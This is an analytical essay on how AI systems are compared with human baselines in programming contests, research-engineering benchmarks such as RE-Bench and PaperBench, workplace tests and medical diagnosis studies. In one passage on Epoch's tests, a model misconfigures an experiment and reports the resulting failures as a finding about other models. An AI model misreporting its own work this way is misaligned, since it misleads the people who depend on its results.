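### Are discarded drafts comparable?

Human contestants at the IOI also discard drafts, and they can write and run as many programs as they like on their own computers without penalty. On this view, a system that generates 1,800 candidates and submits 50 is doing something the human contestants are also allowed to do.

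A student's drafts all take time from the same five hours. Someone who spent ten minutes on each could write 30 in a day, or ten per problem, with no time left for anything else. The time limit therefore restricts a student's drafts without a separate rule. It hardly limits an AI system that writes 200 programs at once, since more hardware can produce more drafts in the same time. Ultra-CC's allowance of 5,400 candidates a day averages 18 a minute over the five hours.

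A student who finds a mistake in one draft also uses that knowledge in the next, which doesn't happen when candidate programs are written in parallel. The nearest AI equivalent is when o3, within a single attempt, writes a slow but reliable program and compares its outputs with those of a faster one. Hundreds of candidates written separately are more like the work of hundreds of students, with a coach choosing which programs to submit.

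Combining all the contestants' solutions may not raise the human score much. At the 2025 ICPC finals it would have added nothing to the winner's result, because St. Petersburg State University solved 11 of the 12 problems and none of the 139 teams solved the other one. Combining solutions could help more at the IOI, which awards partial credit, because different contestants may solve different subtasks.

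Taking away all of the AI's extra attempts would be unfair to the AI. Before the 2026 contest, a general version of Ultra-CC averaged 304 points on the 2025 problems with one program per problem and 502 with the full pipeline. This 198-point difference overstates the AI's advantage from processing, because students can revise up to 49 times after seeing their scores. A closer match to the students' conditions would be one continuous run in which the model submits, reads its score and revises, with no parallel candidates.

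### What ICPC penalty time would do

The 20-minute penalty discourages guessing only when two teams have solved the same number of problems. OpenAI's eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes to its penalty time without affecting its place, because nobody else solved 12 problems.

Gemini would also have come second if penalties and the students' earlier start were counted. Lin and Cheng give its combined time for the ten problems as 677 minutes but do not say whether that includes penalties. If it does not, seven wrong submissions would bring the total to 817, and counting from the students' start would add at most another 100. The University of Tokyo also solved ten problems, with a total of 1,116 minutes, according to the standings at CPHOF, a site that records contest results.

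Yang and colleagues used Nemotron-Cascade 2 to generate up to 1,000 programs per problem for the same finals and submitted those that passed an initial filter. The system solved ten problems, eight of them within 100 submissions each. A problem solved on the hundredth submission would add 1,980 penalty minutes, more than the winning team's total of 1,478 for the whole contest. The other two problems took more than 100 submissions each, so together they would add at least 4,000 minutes.

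Even so, the system would have won a gold medal, which goes to the top four teams. It would have ranked below the two human teams that solved ten problems but, however large its penalty, above every team that solved nine. That puts it fourth, where Yang and colleagues also place it. Unlimited guessing would have lowered its rank by at most two places.

Among teams that solve nine problems, penalty time can decide who wins a medal. The fourth-placed human team solved nine with 865 penalty minutes and won gold, while the 13th-placed team solved nine with 1,199 and missed the medals, which stop at 12th place. At 20 penalty minutes each, 17 more wrong submissions would have cost the fourth-placed team its medal. The smaller model in Ficek and colleagues' study solved 9.4 problems on average over five rounds of up to ten submissions each. They note that nine problems match the fourth-placed team's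 result, but any problem first solved in the second round carries at least 200 penalty minutes, so two such problems would add more than the gap between 4th and 13th.

These calculations assume that a system would submit as freely if wrong answers counted against it. Developers who expected the penalty could make the system test its programs more carefully before submitting, and very fast answers on the easy problems would offset the penalty for some wrong answers on the hard ones. OpenAI's and Google's results show that an AI system can solve ten or more problems without many wrong submissions.

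### Repeated sampling over two weeks

The Japanese contest site AtCoder runs heuristic contests, in which no perfect answer is known and programs compete for the highest score. In one of them, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, contestants had two weeks in 2022 to write programs that scored points by drawing rectangles on a grid of dots. Modern coding agents did not exist yet, so the record shows how people improved over that time without them.

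Researchers later recreated the contest for two AI agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent had five separate 24-hour runs and could submit programs, see their scores and revise them during each run. The researchers compared these runs with the contest's top 10 and top 50 people, using each competitor's best score up to a given time.

To judge whether an agent was learning or just getting more chances, they worked out what repeated sampling would achieve. Suppose one side makes $k_a$ independent attempts at a task and the other makes $k_b$ attempts of the same quality. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side wins with probability

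$$\frac{k_a}{k_a+k_b}$$

A solver with twice as many attempts therefore beats the same solver with half as many two times in three. On the Elo scale used in chess, which turns win rates into ratings, each doubling of attempts adds about 120 points. With repeated sampling, the rating rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, or of the time if attempts come at a steady rate. A competitor who learns from earlier attempts can improve faster.

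The agents improved quickly for a few hours and then levelled off. By the end of the 24 hours, they were gaining less than repeated sampling would have given them. People started more slowly but kept improving for days, eventually faster than repeated sampling would have allowed, and finished far ahead. Here too, the same amount of extra time would help people more than agents.

The comparison probably makes the human curve look too good. The researchers picked the top 10 and top 50 from the final standings, which favours people who improved late, while they kept all five runs of each agent. The agents also had one day, while the humans had fourteen. The agents had levelled off by then, which suggests that more time would have helped them little, but nobody ran them for two weeks to check, and the comparison covers only one problem.

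Results from shorter heuristic contests partly fit the pattern. An agent from Sakana AI, which sampled heavily from several models, beat 804 people in a four-hour contest. In the ten-hour final of AtCoder's 2025 World Tour, an OpenAI model led for most of the contest before the programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it.

OpenAI's 2026 system did not fade in the same way. It won the two-day heuristic final by a wide margin, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). It then solved all five problems in the algorithm final, scoring 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher describing the system as a model with no internet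 access and a small scaffold for using more computation.

Relaxed submission rules can't explain the heuristic win. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* requires at least five minutes between submissions and ranks competitors by their last submission, run on new inputs. Extra submissions therefore gave feedback without adding chances for a lucky final score. Hidden attempts could still have mattered, and the ban on submissions from 22:00 to 08:00 would not stop an AI system from working overnight. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI system's score.

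## Research engineering: equal hours, equal money or equal attempts

In AtCoder's two-week contest, the AI agents improved fastest at first but people finished far ahead, so the result depended on when the comparison stopped. The same is true of research engineering, the programming and experimenting that go into building AI models. In 2024, METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts over equal amounts of time.

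RE-Bench has seven tasks, which METR calls environments. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists them all. One is to make a training script run faster without changing what it does. Another is to repair a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside the model), and a third is to build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation. METR's Beth Barnes explains in the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions* that twists like the last one make it harder to succeed by repeating a memorised solution. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, about ten per environment.

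METR gave human experts and AI agents the same total time for each environment and counted only each side's best attempt. If the total were 16 hours, for example, the human score would be the better of two experts' eight-hour attempts, while an AI agent could make 32 half-hour attempts. The best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts at the shortest total, but the experts overtook them at longer totals.

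Each expert worked for only eight hours, so any longer human total combines several people's work. The human score rises with total hours because there are more experts to choose from, and experts probably differ from one another more than runs of one model do. RE-Bench therefore doesn't show what a single expert could achieve in a week.

The comparison would change if something other than total hours were held equal. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, a 2026 post by METR staff, notes that a single AI attempt typically stops improving after a while. Giving each side one long attempt would therefore help people more than equal total hours do. According to the post, equal money would help the AI more than equal hours do, because AI agents cost much less than experts.

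### Why extra attempts help on RE-Bench

On most RE-Bench tasks, the solver can run a scoring function on its current solution at any time. A simple scaffold can therefore make many short attempts in sequence and submit the one with the highest score, so the AI could achieve the best-of-k score in practice. Brown and colleagues had no such way to check solutions to their mathematical word problems.

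METR's staff expected extra attempts to stop helping fairly soon, and there was a hint of this between 12 and 20 attempts. With more data, though, the scores kept rising in nearly a straight line. A simple model shows how this can happen. If the scores of separate attempts follow an exponential distribution with mean $\theta$, the expected best of $k$ attempts is

$$\theta\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1k\right)\approx\theta\,(\ln k+0.58)$$

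Each doubling of attempts then adds about $0.69\,\theta$, which gives a straight line when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic scale. Going from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 helps about as much as going from 10 to 20 but takes a hundred times as many extra attempts. The curve flattens if very high scores are rarer than assumed here, as in a bell-shaped distribution, or if the task has a maximum score.

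### PaperBench gave people more time and more chances

In OpenAI's research engineering benchmark, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, writing all the code and running the experiments. A language model then graded the results against detailed rubrics. The agents could see neither the rubrics nor a score.

For the human baseline, eight people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD worked on four of the papers. OpenAI collected three attempts per paper and assigned people to the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, it compared the three attempts and let only the best one continue. On the three papers with full-length attempts, the selected people averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

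Several of these conditions favoured the people. Their score was the best of three attempts, while the AI's was an average over three runs. They had 48 hours, while the agents had at most 12 in the main experiment. They could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and some had a faster processor than the agents did. However, the 48 hours included time when experiments ran unattended, such as overnight, so the people worked for less than 48 hours.

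The shorter time limit probably lowered o1's score very little. In a 36-hour run, o1 led at first but mostly stopped improving after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues note that the same pattern had appeared in RE-Bench. On the full set of 20 papers, extending the limit from 12 to 36 hours raised o1's score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

The scaffold mattered much more. With OpenAI's basic scaffold, o1 often stopped early and scored 13.2%. A second scaffold, which prevented it from stopping early and prompted it to work in small steps, raised the score to 24.4% within the same 12 hours. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, so using one scaffold for every model would also have favored some models over others.

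The benefit people got from the best-of-three rule is harder to estimate. If scores for attempts at the same paper are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For selection alone to explain the 14.8-point gap, the standard deviation would have to be about 17 points, which is wide for scores around 40%. Selecting after one week would also have helped less than selecting at the end. So the people would probably have been ahead without the rule, though perhaps by much less.

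Conclusions about o1 also influenced how later researchers tested other systems. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a lighter version of PaperBench and capped the same two scaffolds at one hour, because Starace and colleagues had found little improvement after that. A newer model might have kept improving after the first hour.

### The argument for matching by cost

In their post, METR's staff argue that many benchmarks understate what AI can do because the agents do far too little work. They propose letting an AI use tokens, the units of text that models process and developers pay for, until its performance stops improving. Those who care about cost could instead stop the AI once its tokens have cost more than a person would.

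One of the post's examples is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The benchmark's author estimates that each problem would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. Another example is PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to improve a language model. Some agents stop after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tend to score higher. That correlation is weak evidence for the post's argument, since better agents may also work longer. The post doesn't report how agents score on either benchmark when they spend as much as a person would cost.

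PaperBench shows why more money does not always help. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 per paper. At $100 an hour, 48 hours of an expert's work would cost as much as 12 such runs. But o1 had no access to the rubric, so it had no reliable way to choose the best of the 12. It also gained little from working longer on a single run. The post accepts that the short time limit was reasonable for the models of April 2025 and predicts that those of April 2026 could make better use of a larger budget.

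More tokens help if they sometimes produce a better answer and a person or program can recognise it. Both conditions held in the programming contests, where systems gained a lot from extra candidate programs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 solved few new problems after its first eight runs, so the first condition mostly failed.

METR's staff expect extra tokens to help most with large software projects that can be divided into parts and with experiments that reward trying many cheap options, though they say the limits are still unclear. Their argument is therefore probably right for tasks like those in RE-Bench, but it is unproven for tasks with no visible score and would need to be tested separately on each benchmark.

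A fair comparison at equal cost would also include the cost of checking the AI's work. Kwa and colleagues had METR's programmers grade AI solutions to real problems in METR's code. Grading took 3.5 minutes on average, while the programmers could fix some of the easier problems themselves in about five minutes. For those easier problems, cheap AI attempts save little money if a person has to read each one.

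### Rating tasks by how long people take

METR's best-known measure uses human time differently. It does not give people and AI the same number of hours. Instead, it rates each task by how long people take and then finds the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR calls this length the AI's 50% time horizon. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to the AI's results:

$$p_{\text{success}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

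Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $h$ is the AI's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The tasks came from three collections. METR's employees timed themselves on 66 very short tasks, such as picking which file is likely to contain a password. For 97 longer tasks in software, machine learning and security, METR mostly hired contractors with about five years' experience. It paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, recorded their screens and barred them from using AI tools. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human baseline.

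The other seven tasks were the RE-Bench tasks. METR rated each at eight hours and counted an AI attempt as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised the score the AI had to match.

### Leaving out the human failures

A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it, so human failures are left out. METR typically ran each AI eight times per task and counted its failures as well as its successes. This difference affects many of the longer tasks, because only 286 of the 558 human attempts outside the collection of very short tasks succeeded.

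Suppose four people try a task. Two finish in three hours, and the other two are still stuck after eight. The task is rated at three hours because the rating ignores the failures. An AI that can do such tasks therefore gets a shorter horizon than it would if the failures counted. Kwa and colleagues say that this effect is greatest for the longest tasks, where people often failed more than half the time, and that it probably makes AI look worse than it is.

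Counting every human failure would cause the opposite problem. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for the AI systems, it came to only about 1.5 hours, compared with 110 minutes for o3, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider the human figure artificially low, largely because the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so that they could move on to tasks with better expected pay. Some contractors also lacked the right expertise.

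The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an extreme example of how much human motivation can matter. It uses a different kind of horizon, apparently the task length at which an AI's success rate falls below people's. The horizon in the title is more than 800,000 years, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

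The human and AI success curves are presumably almost parallel, so a small change in one can shift their crossing point a lot. The same change in the human baseline shifted the post's estimate of when AI would reach human level much less, from early to late 2026. When the human baseline is this uncertain, a date estimated from the trend is more stable than any one model's horizon.

### Contractors and maintainers

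METR also compared contractors with the maintainers of one of its code repositories. On four problems that both groups attempted, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. On another problem, a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes, while a maintainer finished in 20 minutes.

The AI systems' results matched the contractors' times more closely than the maintainers'. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and no AI system completed it in about 30 runs. If METR rated such work by the maintainers' times, a horizon of 110 minutes would shrink to between 6 and 22 minutes. But the ratio between the contractors' and maintainers' times comes from only four problems, and METR designed most of the tasks behind its published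 horizons to need little background knowledge.

Contractors are the right comparison for ability under similar conditions, because they and the AI are both new to the code. A company deciding whether to give a repair to an AI or to the employee who wrote the code should use that employee's time as the baseline. An AI with a two-hour horizon on METR's scale could therefore fail at jobs that the employee finishes in minutes.

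### What METR has revised

In January 2026, METR released new estimates using more tasks and new software for running the tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that the new horizons generally fall within the earlier confidence intervals, although the trend looks slightly different. The collection had grown to about 230 tasks by March, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Some of the human times are still estimated rather than measured, so that source of uncertainty remains.

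The collection is also running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less and that even the enlarged collection was nearly saturated, meaning the best models solved almost all of it. Measuring stronger models requires much longer tasks, which are the most expensive to test on people. If people fail at them even more often, leaving out failures will distort the ratings more.

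### Judging finished work by a professional standard

Some newer tests judge the AI's finished work by what a client or employer would accept, without trying to match hours, money or attempts. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached that level on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The benchmark's designers also gave the newer models stronger scaffolds, so the improvement does not come from the models alone.

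Epoch AI similarly tests models on its own work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks. The top two averaged 65%, meaning their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements. Hong and colleagues consider a task failed if a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

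Results were similar for newer models in the November round. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, so AI again did better against an outsider than against the organisation's own staff.

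The models had to gather the context they needed and use tools, and people graded the results. The human baseline was a standard of quality, and no group of employees worked under the same time limit or budget. This design suits testing whether Epoch can hand over a task. It is weaker evidence of relative ability, because an employee can revise an inadequate first draft after getting comments, while the models' work apparently had to pass as submitted.

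Epoch's choice of tasks also lowers the score. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Adding a twelfth task with a score of 100% to 11 tasks averaging 65% would raise the average to about 68%. The removal matters more for the claim that no model met the standard on any task, since Epoch had already removed one that a model could do.

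More attempts might have improved the models' work, but the models would have needed to recognise which attempt was best. Hong found that they relied on their first attempts in research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported this as a finding about those models' abilities, which is the kind of mistake that METR's staff criticise in benchmarks.

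## Medical diagnosis: doctors without references against a tuned system

Epoch AI let its models gather information and use tools, much as an employee would. In some of the best-known comparisons in medicine, doctors had to work without their usual tools. At work, doctors look things up, ask colleagues and refer patients to specialists, so testing them without these options will understate what they can do.

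In 2025, Microsoft reported that its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 20% for experienced doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) point out in *AI vs doctors* that this result became the basis for bold claims that the technology is better than human doctors.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 304 cases published between 2017 and 2025 in a New England Journal of Medicine series where an expert reasons through a difficult real case. The Microsoft team turned each case into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI reads a summary of two or three sentences, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the requests and makes up plausible results for tests the published case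 does not mention. Another language model marks the diagnosis, counting it as correct if any error would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

The human group consisted of 21 doctors from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, completed about 36 each and spent 11.8 minutes per case. They could take as much time and order as many tests as they liked, but they could not use search engines, language models or other outside sources of medical information.

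MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the panel's work. The team refined the system on the 248 older cases and held back the 56 cases given to the human doctors until the design was final.

| Arm | Accuracy | Cost of visits and tests per case |
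|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

### How much the orchestration adds

The headline gap is 65.6 points, and plain o3 with a short prompt accounts for 58.7 of them. The panel of simulated doctors adds 3.3 points, and ensembling, in which a further panel picks the best diagnosis from several separate runs, adds another 3.6. In the terms of the earlier identity:

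$$85.5-19.9=(78.6-19.9)+(6.9-0)$$

So about nine-tenths of the gap existed before any orchestration. The 3.3-point gain was not statistically significant, although the ensemble's gain over plain o3 was. The ensemble's separate runs may also order different tests, so part of its advantage could come from having more information about the patient.

Orchestration matters much more for cost. Plain o3 spent more than two and a half times as much on tests as the doctors did. With a budget, MAI-DxO was slightly more accurate than plain o3 and about 20% cheaper than the doctors. GPT-4o, the only plain model in the table that spent about as much as the doctors, beat them by 29 points, while the budgeted system beat them by 60. Part of that difference comes from o3 being a better model than GPT-4o, so it doesn't isolate the effect of orchestration at that price. The 85.5% accuracy came from an ensemble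 that cost 2.4 times as much as the doctors, so it was not achieved together with the 20% saving.

Two other differences between the arms are minor. The AI scores cover all 304 cases and the doctors' cover 56, but the AI tended to do better on those 56, where MAI-DxO scored 83.9%. The AI could also request several questions or tests at once, while the doctors' interface took them one at a time. When the team limited MAI-DxO to one request at a time, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its costs fell.

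### What barring search does to the doctors' score

Nori and colleagues say they imposed the restriction because the original cases are online, so a doctor with a search engine might look up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, and the team wanted to measure the doctors' own ability rather than another AI's. They acknowledge that doctors in practice can use search engines, textbooks, guidelines and colleagues.

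In a podcast episode about the study, Behind the Knife's *journal review in artificial intelligence four times better than us*, the physician Adam Rodman called this a pretty decent justification and did not count it against the study. He also pointed to a Google study that did let doctors search.

That study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), is the best evidence on how much the restriction matters. It gave 20 American internists 302 cases from the same journal series. For each case, the doctors read the whole presentation at once and listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. They then revised the list, either with search engines and other standard resources or with those resources plus AMIE, Google's medical language model.

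Among the doctors who got only the standard resources, the share of lists that included the right diagnosis rose from 36.1% to 44.4%. AMIE working alone reached 59.1%, so these resources cut the AI's lead by over a third, from 23.0 points to 14.7. On a stricter measure that counts only the top diagnosis on each list, the doctors rose from about 16% to 24.3% and AMIE scored 29.2%, so the resources cut the lead by more than half.

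These doctors could search the open web for cases that were already published, which is what Microsoft wanted to prevent. Yet the right diagnosis newly appeared on their lists in only 37 of 302 cases, so even if they had found the published answer in all 37, that would be 12% of the cases. The tool they used most was UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. Researchers worried about lookups could allow something like it and still block general search.

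If search had helped Microsoft's doctors as much as it helped Google's, their score would have risen from 19.9% to between 28% and 30%, depending on whether the gain is measured in points or as a proportion. Plain o3 would still have led by about 50 points. This is a rough estimate, since the two studies used different exercises. It could be too high because Google's doctors got a second look at each case along with the search tools, and no group got the second look alone. It could be too low if doctors who had already written down a list were reluctant to change it, as some reported when using AMIE.

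Some of the imbalances in Google's comparison favoured the doctors, who saw the images and tables while AMIE got only the main text. Others favoured AMIE. The doctors earned a standard fee with no bonus for accuracy, and they spent only about seven minutes searching. AMIE also always listed ten diagnoses, while the doctors' unaided lists typically had six, but cutting AMIE's lists to the same length as the doctors' left its accuracy at 59.4%.

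### Generalists on specialist cases

The choice of doctors probably lowered the human score too. Microsoft's exercise used generalists because the cases cover so many fields, and Nori and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master them all. The doctors could ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, but not refer the patient. Nori and colleagues explain that in practice a primary care doctor facing a complex cancer would send the patient to an oncologist, who would order the decisive tests. They leave open whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or whole hospital teams.

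The best of the 21 doctors got 41% right. If all of them had been equally skilled and had answered 36 cases each, the top score would have been about 33% by luck alone. So the doctors probably differed in skill, unless the top scorer answered unusually few cases. Plain GPT-4o still scored higher than 41%, but all 21 doctors were generalists, so the top score is weak evidence of how well a specialist would do.

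The existing data would allow a team score. The doctors gave 764 diagnoses, nearly 14 per case, so one could take the most common answer for each case or count the cases that at least one doctor solved. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians*, used a human baseline of this sort, the majority vote of readers of the medical website Medscape on 1,426 case questions. This gives the human side the benefit of pooling.

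McDuff and colleagues' results by field suggest that expertise and references work best together. On internal medicine cases, the internists included the right diagnosis 34.6% of the time without help and 47.8% with search. On neurology cases, they improved only from 31.7% to 36.6%. The smaller gain may be chance, since there were just 42 neurology cases, but some doctors did say that searching was difficult when they did not know where to start, which a specialist would more often know. If expertise does make search more useful, a test that bars references and leaves out specialists lowers human performance by more than the separate effects of the two restrictions combined.

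*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) compared the journal's published expert discussions, the closest thing to a specialist baseline, with ones written by Dr. CaBot, a system built around o3. CaBot could search a database of 1.6 million medical abstracts up to 25 times and was given two earlier discussions as examples of style. Five internal medicine doctors read both versions of each case without knowing who had written which. They identified the author correctly in only 26% of trials and rated CaBot's discussions higher than the experts' for overall quality, justification, citations and engagement.

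The human side of this comparison was strong, and both sides could draw on the literature. But the doctors were rating written arguments, and a well-argued discussion can reach the wrong diagnosis. The study also excluded cases in which the expert's discussion used figures or tables, which removed some of the experts' more elaborate work. The study supports the idea that a model can match specialists on these cases, but it doesn't show how many more of them a specialist would solve than Microsoft's generalists did.

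### Doctors who had the model and still trailed it

Doctors can still score lower than an AI when they have references, or even the AI itself, to help them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). When the researchers themselves gave GPT-4 the same cases, it scored 92%.

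The trial became well known because GPT-4 did better alone than with a doctor. The obvious explanation is that the researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone, while the doctors had to work out their own. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

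Time and scoring may also have contributed to GPT-4's lead. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case, whether or not they had GPT-4. Answers earned points for possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and up to three next steps. A doctor who reached the right diagnosis but wrote down little of the reasoning would lose points, while a model can write out every part of the answer in seconds. The 92% score therefore partly reflects how thoroughly the answers were written out. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than doctors with ordinary resources, but the interval ran from 2 to 30 points, so the difference could have been small.

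GPT-4 is long out of date, so we can infer little from the trial about how current models would compare with doctors. The trial is still a useful warning about human baselines, because a study can truthfully report that its doctors had access to a tool even if they got almost nothing out of it. In McDuff and colleagues' study, doctors who used AMIE listed the right diagnosis 51.7% of the time, a clear improvement on their unaided lists, but they too did worse than the model alone, which listed it 59.1% of the time.

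### Consultations by text chat

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), also from Google, had AMIE and primary care doctors each interview actors playing patients. The format followed a standard practical exam for medical students, except that everyone typed. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. It had been trained for this kind of dialogue and used a reasoning procedure to improve its answers.

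The doctors and the model had the same patients and the same chat window, but text chat is how a language model normally works. The Google team acknowledges that the doctors were not used to it for remote consultations, and warns against treating the study as representative of usual practice. Unlike the model, the doctors also lost information they would normally have. In a clinic, they can see that a patient is pale or breathless, hear hesitation in an answer and examine a painful abdomen.

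*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a later version of the test in which the actors could upload skin photos, lab results and heart tracings. This gave the doctors back some of the information they would normally have, although they still had to type. It is uncertain how much typing hurt their performance. In the persuasion experiments, limiting an AI to human typing speed and message length removed its lead over coached debaters, but a medical interview depends less than persuasion does on how many facts one side can produce. Having a group of doctors talk to the same actors by phone or video would measure the effect of typing directly.

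The chat results are most relevant to services that offer consultations by text. They probably overstate the AI's advantage in an ordinary clinic.

### Second opinions from emergency records

A stronger comparison uses unedited records from real patients instead of cases prepared for teaching. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, took 76 emergency cases from a Boston hospital and gave the text of the records to OpenAI's o1 and to two experienced internal medicine doctors. The model and each doctor listed possible diagnoses at three stages, using only what the record contained by then. The researchers cut every list to five entries and standardised the wording, and two other doctors graded the lists without knowing the source. The graders mostly said they could not tell whether a list came from a person or an AI.

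| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The figures give the share of lists that included the right diagnosis or one very close to it. Neither side had extra attempts, and the AI had no elaborate scaffold, so the two sides were much more evenly matched than in Microsoft's comparison. The model did significantly better at the first two stages. At admission, its lead over Doctor 1 was two patients out of 76, which is well within the graders' range of disagreement. They gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

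With only two doctors, the human baseline is very uncertain. At the second stage their scores were 9.2 points apart, almost as much as o1's lead over the better doctor. A third doctor could have moved the human average noticeably in either direction.

The matching also covered only the written record. The two doctors could not see or question the patients, and they were internists reading emergency notes. By the later stages, those notes included the treating doctors' assessments, so both o1 and the internists were partly relying on other people's diagnostic work. The study did not compare o1 with the doctors who had treated the patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release saying that the AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions",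 because the task was to write second opinions, not to manage patients in real time. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency decisions often depend more on urgency and immediate treatment than on the exact diagnosis.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, reported nearly the same emergency results. The published version drops "superhuman" from its title, which seems appropriate because the model's lead was over only two doctors.

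### Human scores borrowed from earlier trials

The gap was much larger in another test from the same publication, where the doctors did have their normal resources. On five cases about managing a patient's care, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, while doctors using those resources scored 34%. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. The human scores came from an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors could use UpToDate and Google, and half of them also had GPT-4.

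The scoring might explain this gap, but a ban on references cannot. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the scoring adds up points across 22 items and takes none away for wrong or unnecessary tests. An AI that lists everything would then outscore a doctor who gives a short, sensible plan. Listing everything is bad practice with real patients, because tests cost money and can cause harm.

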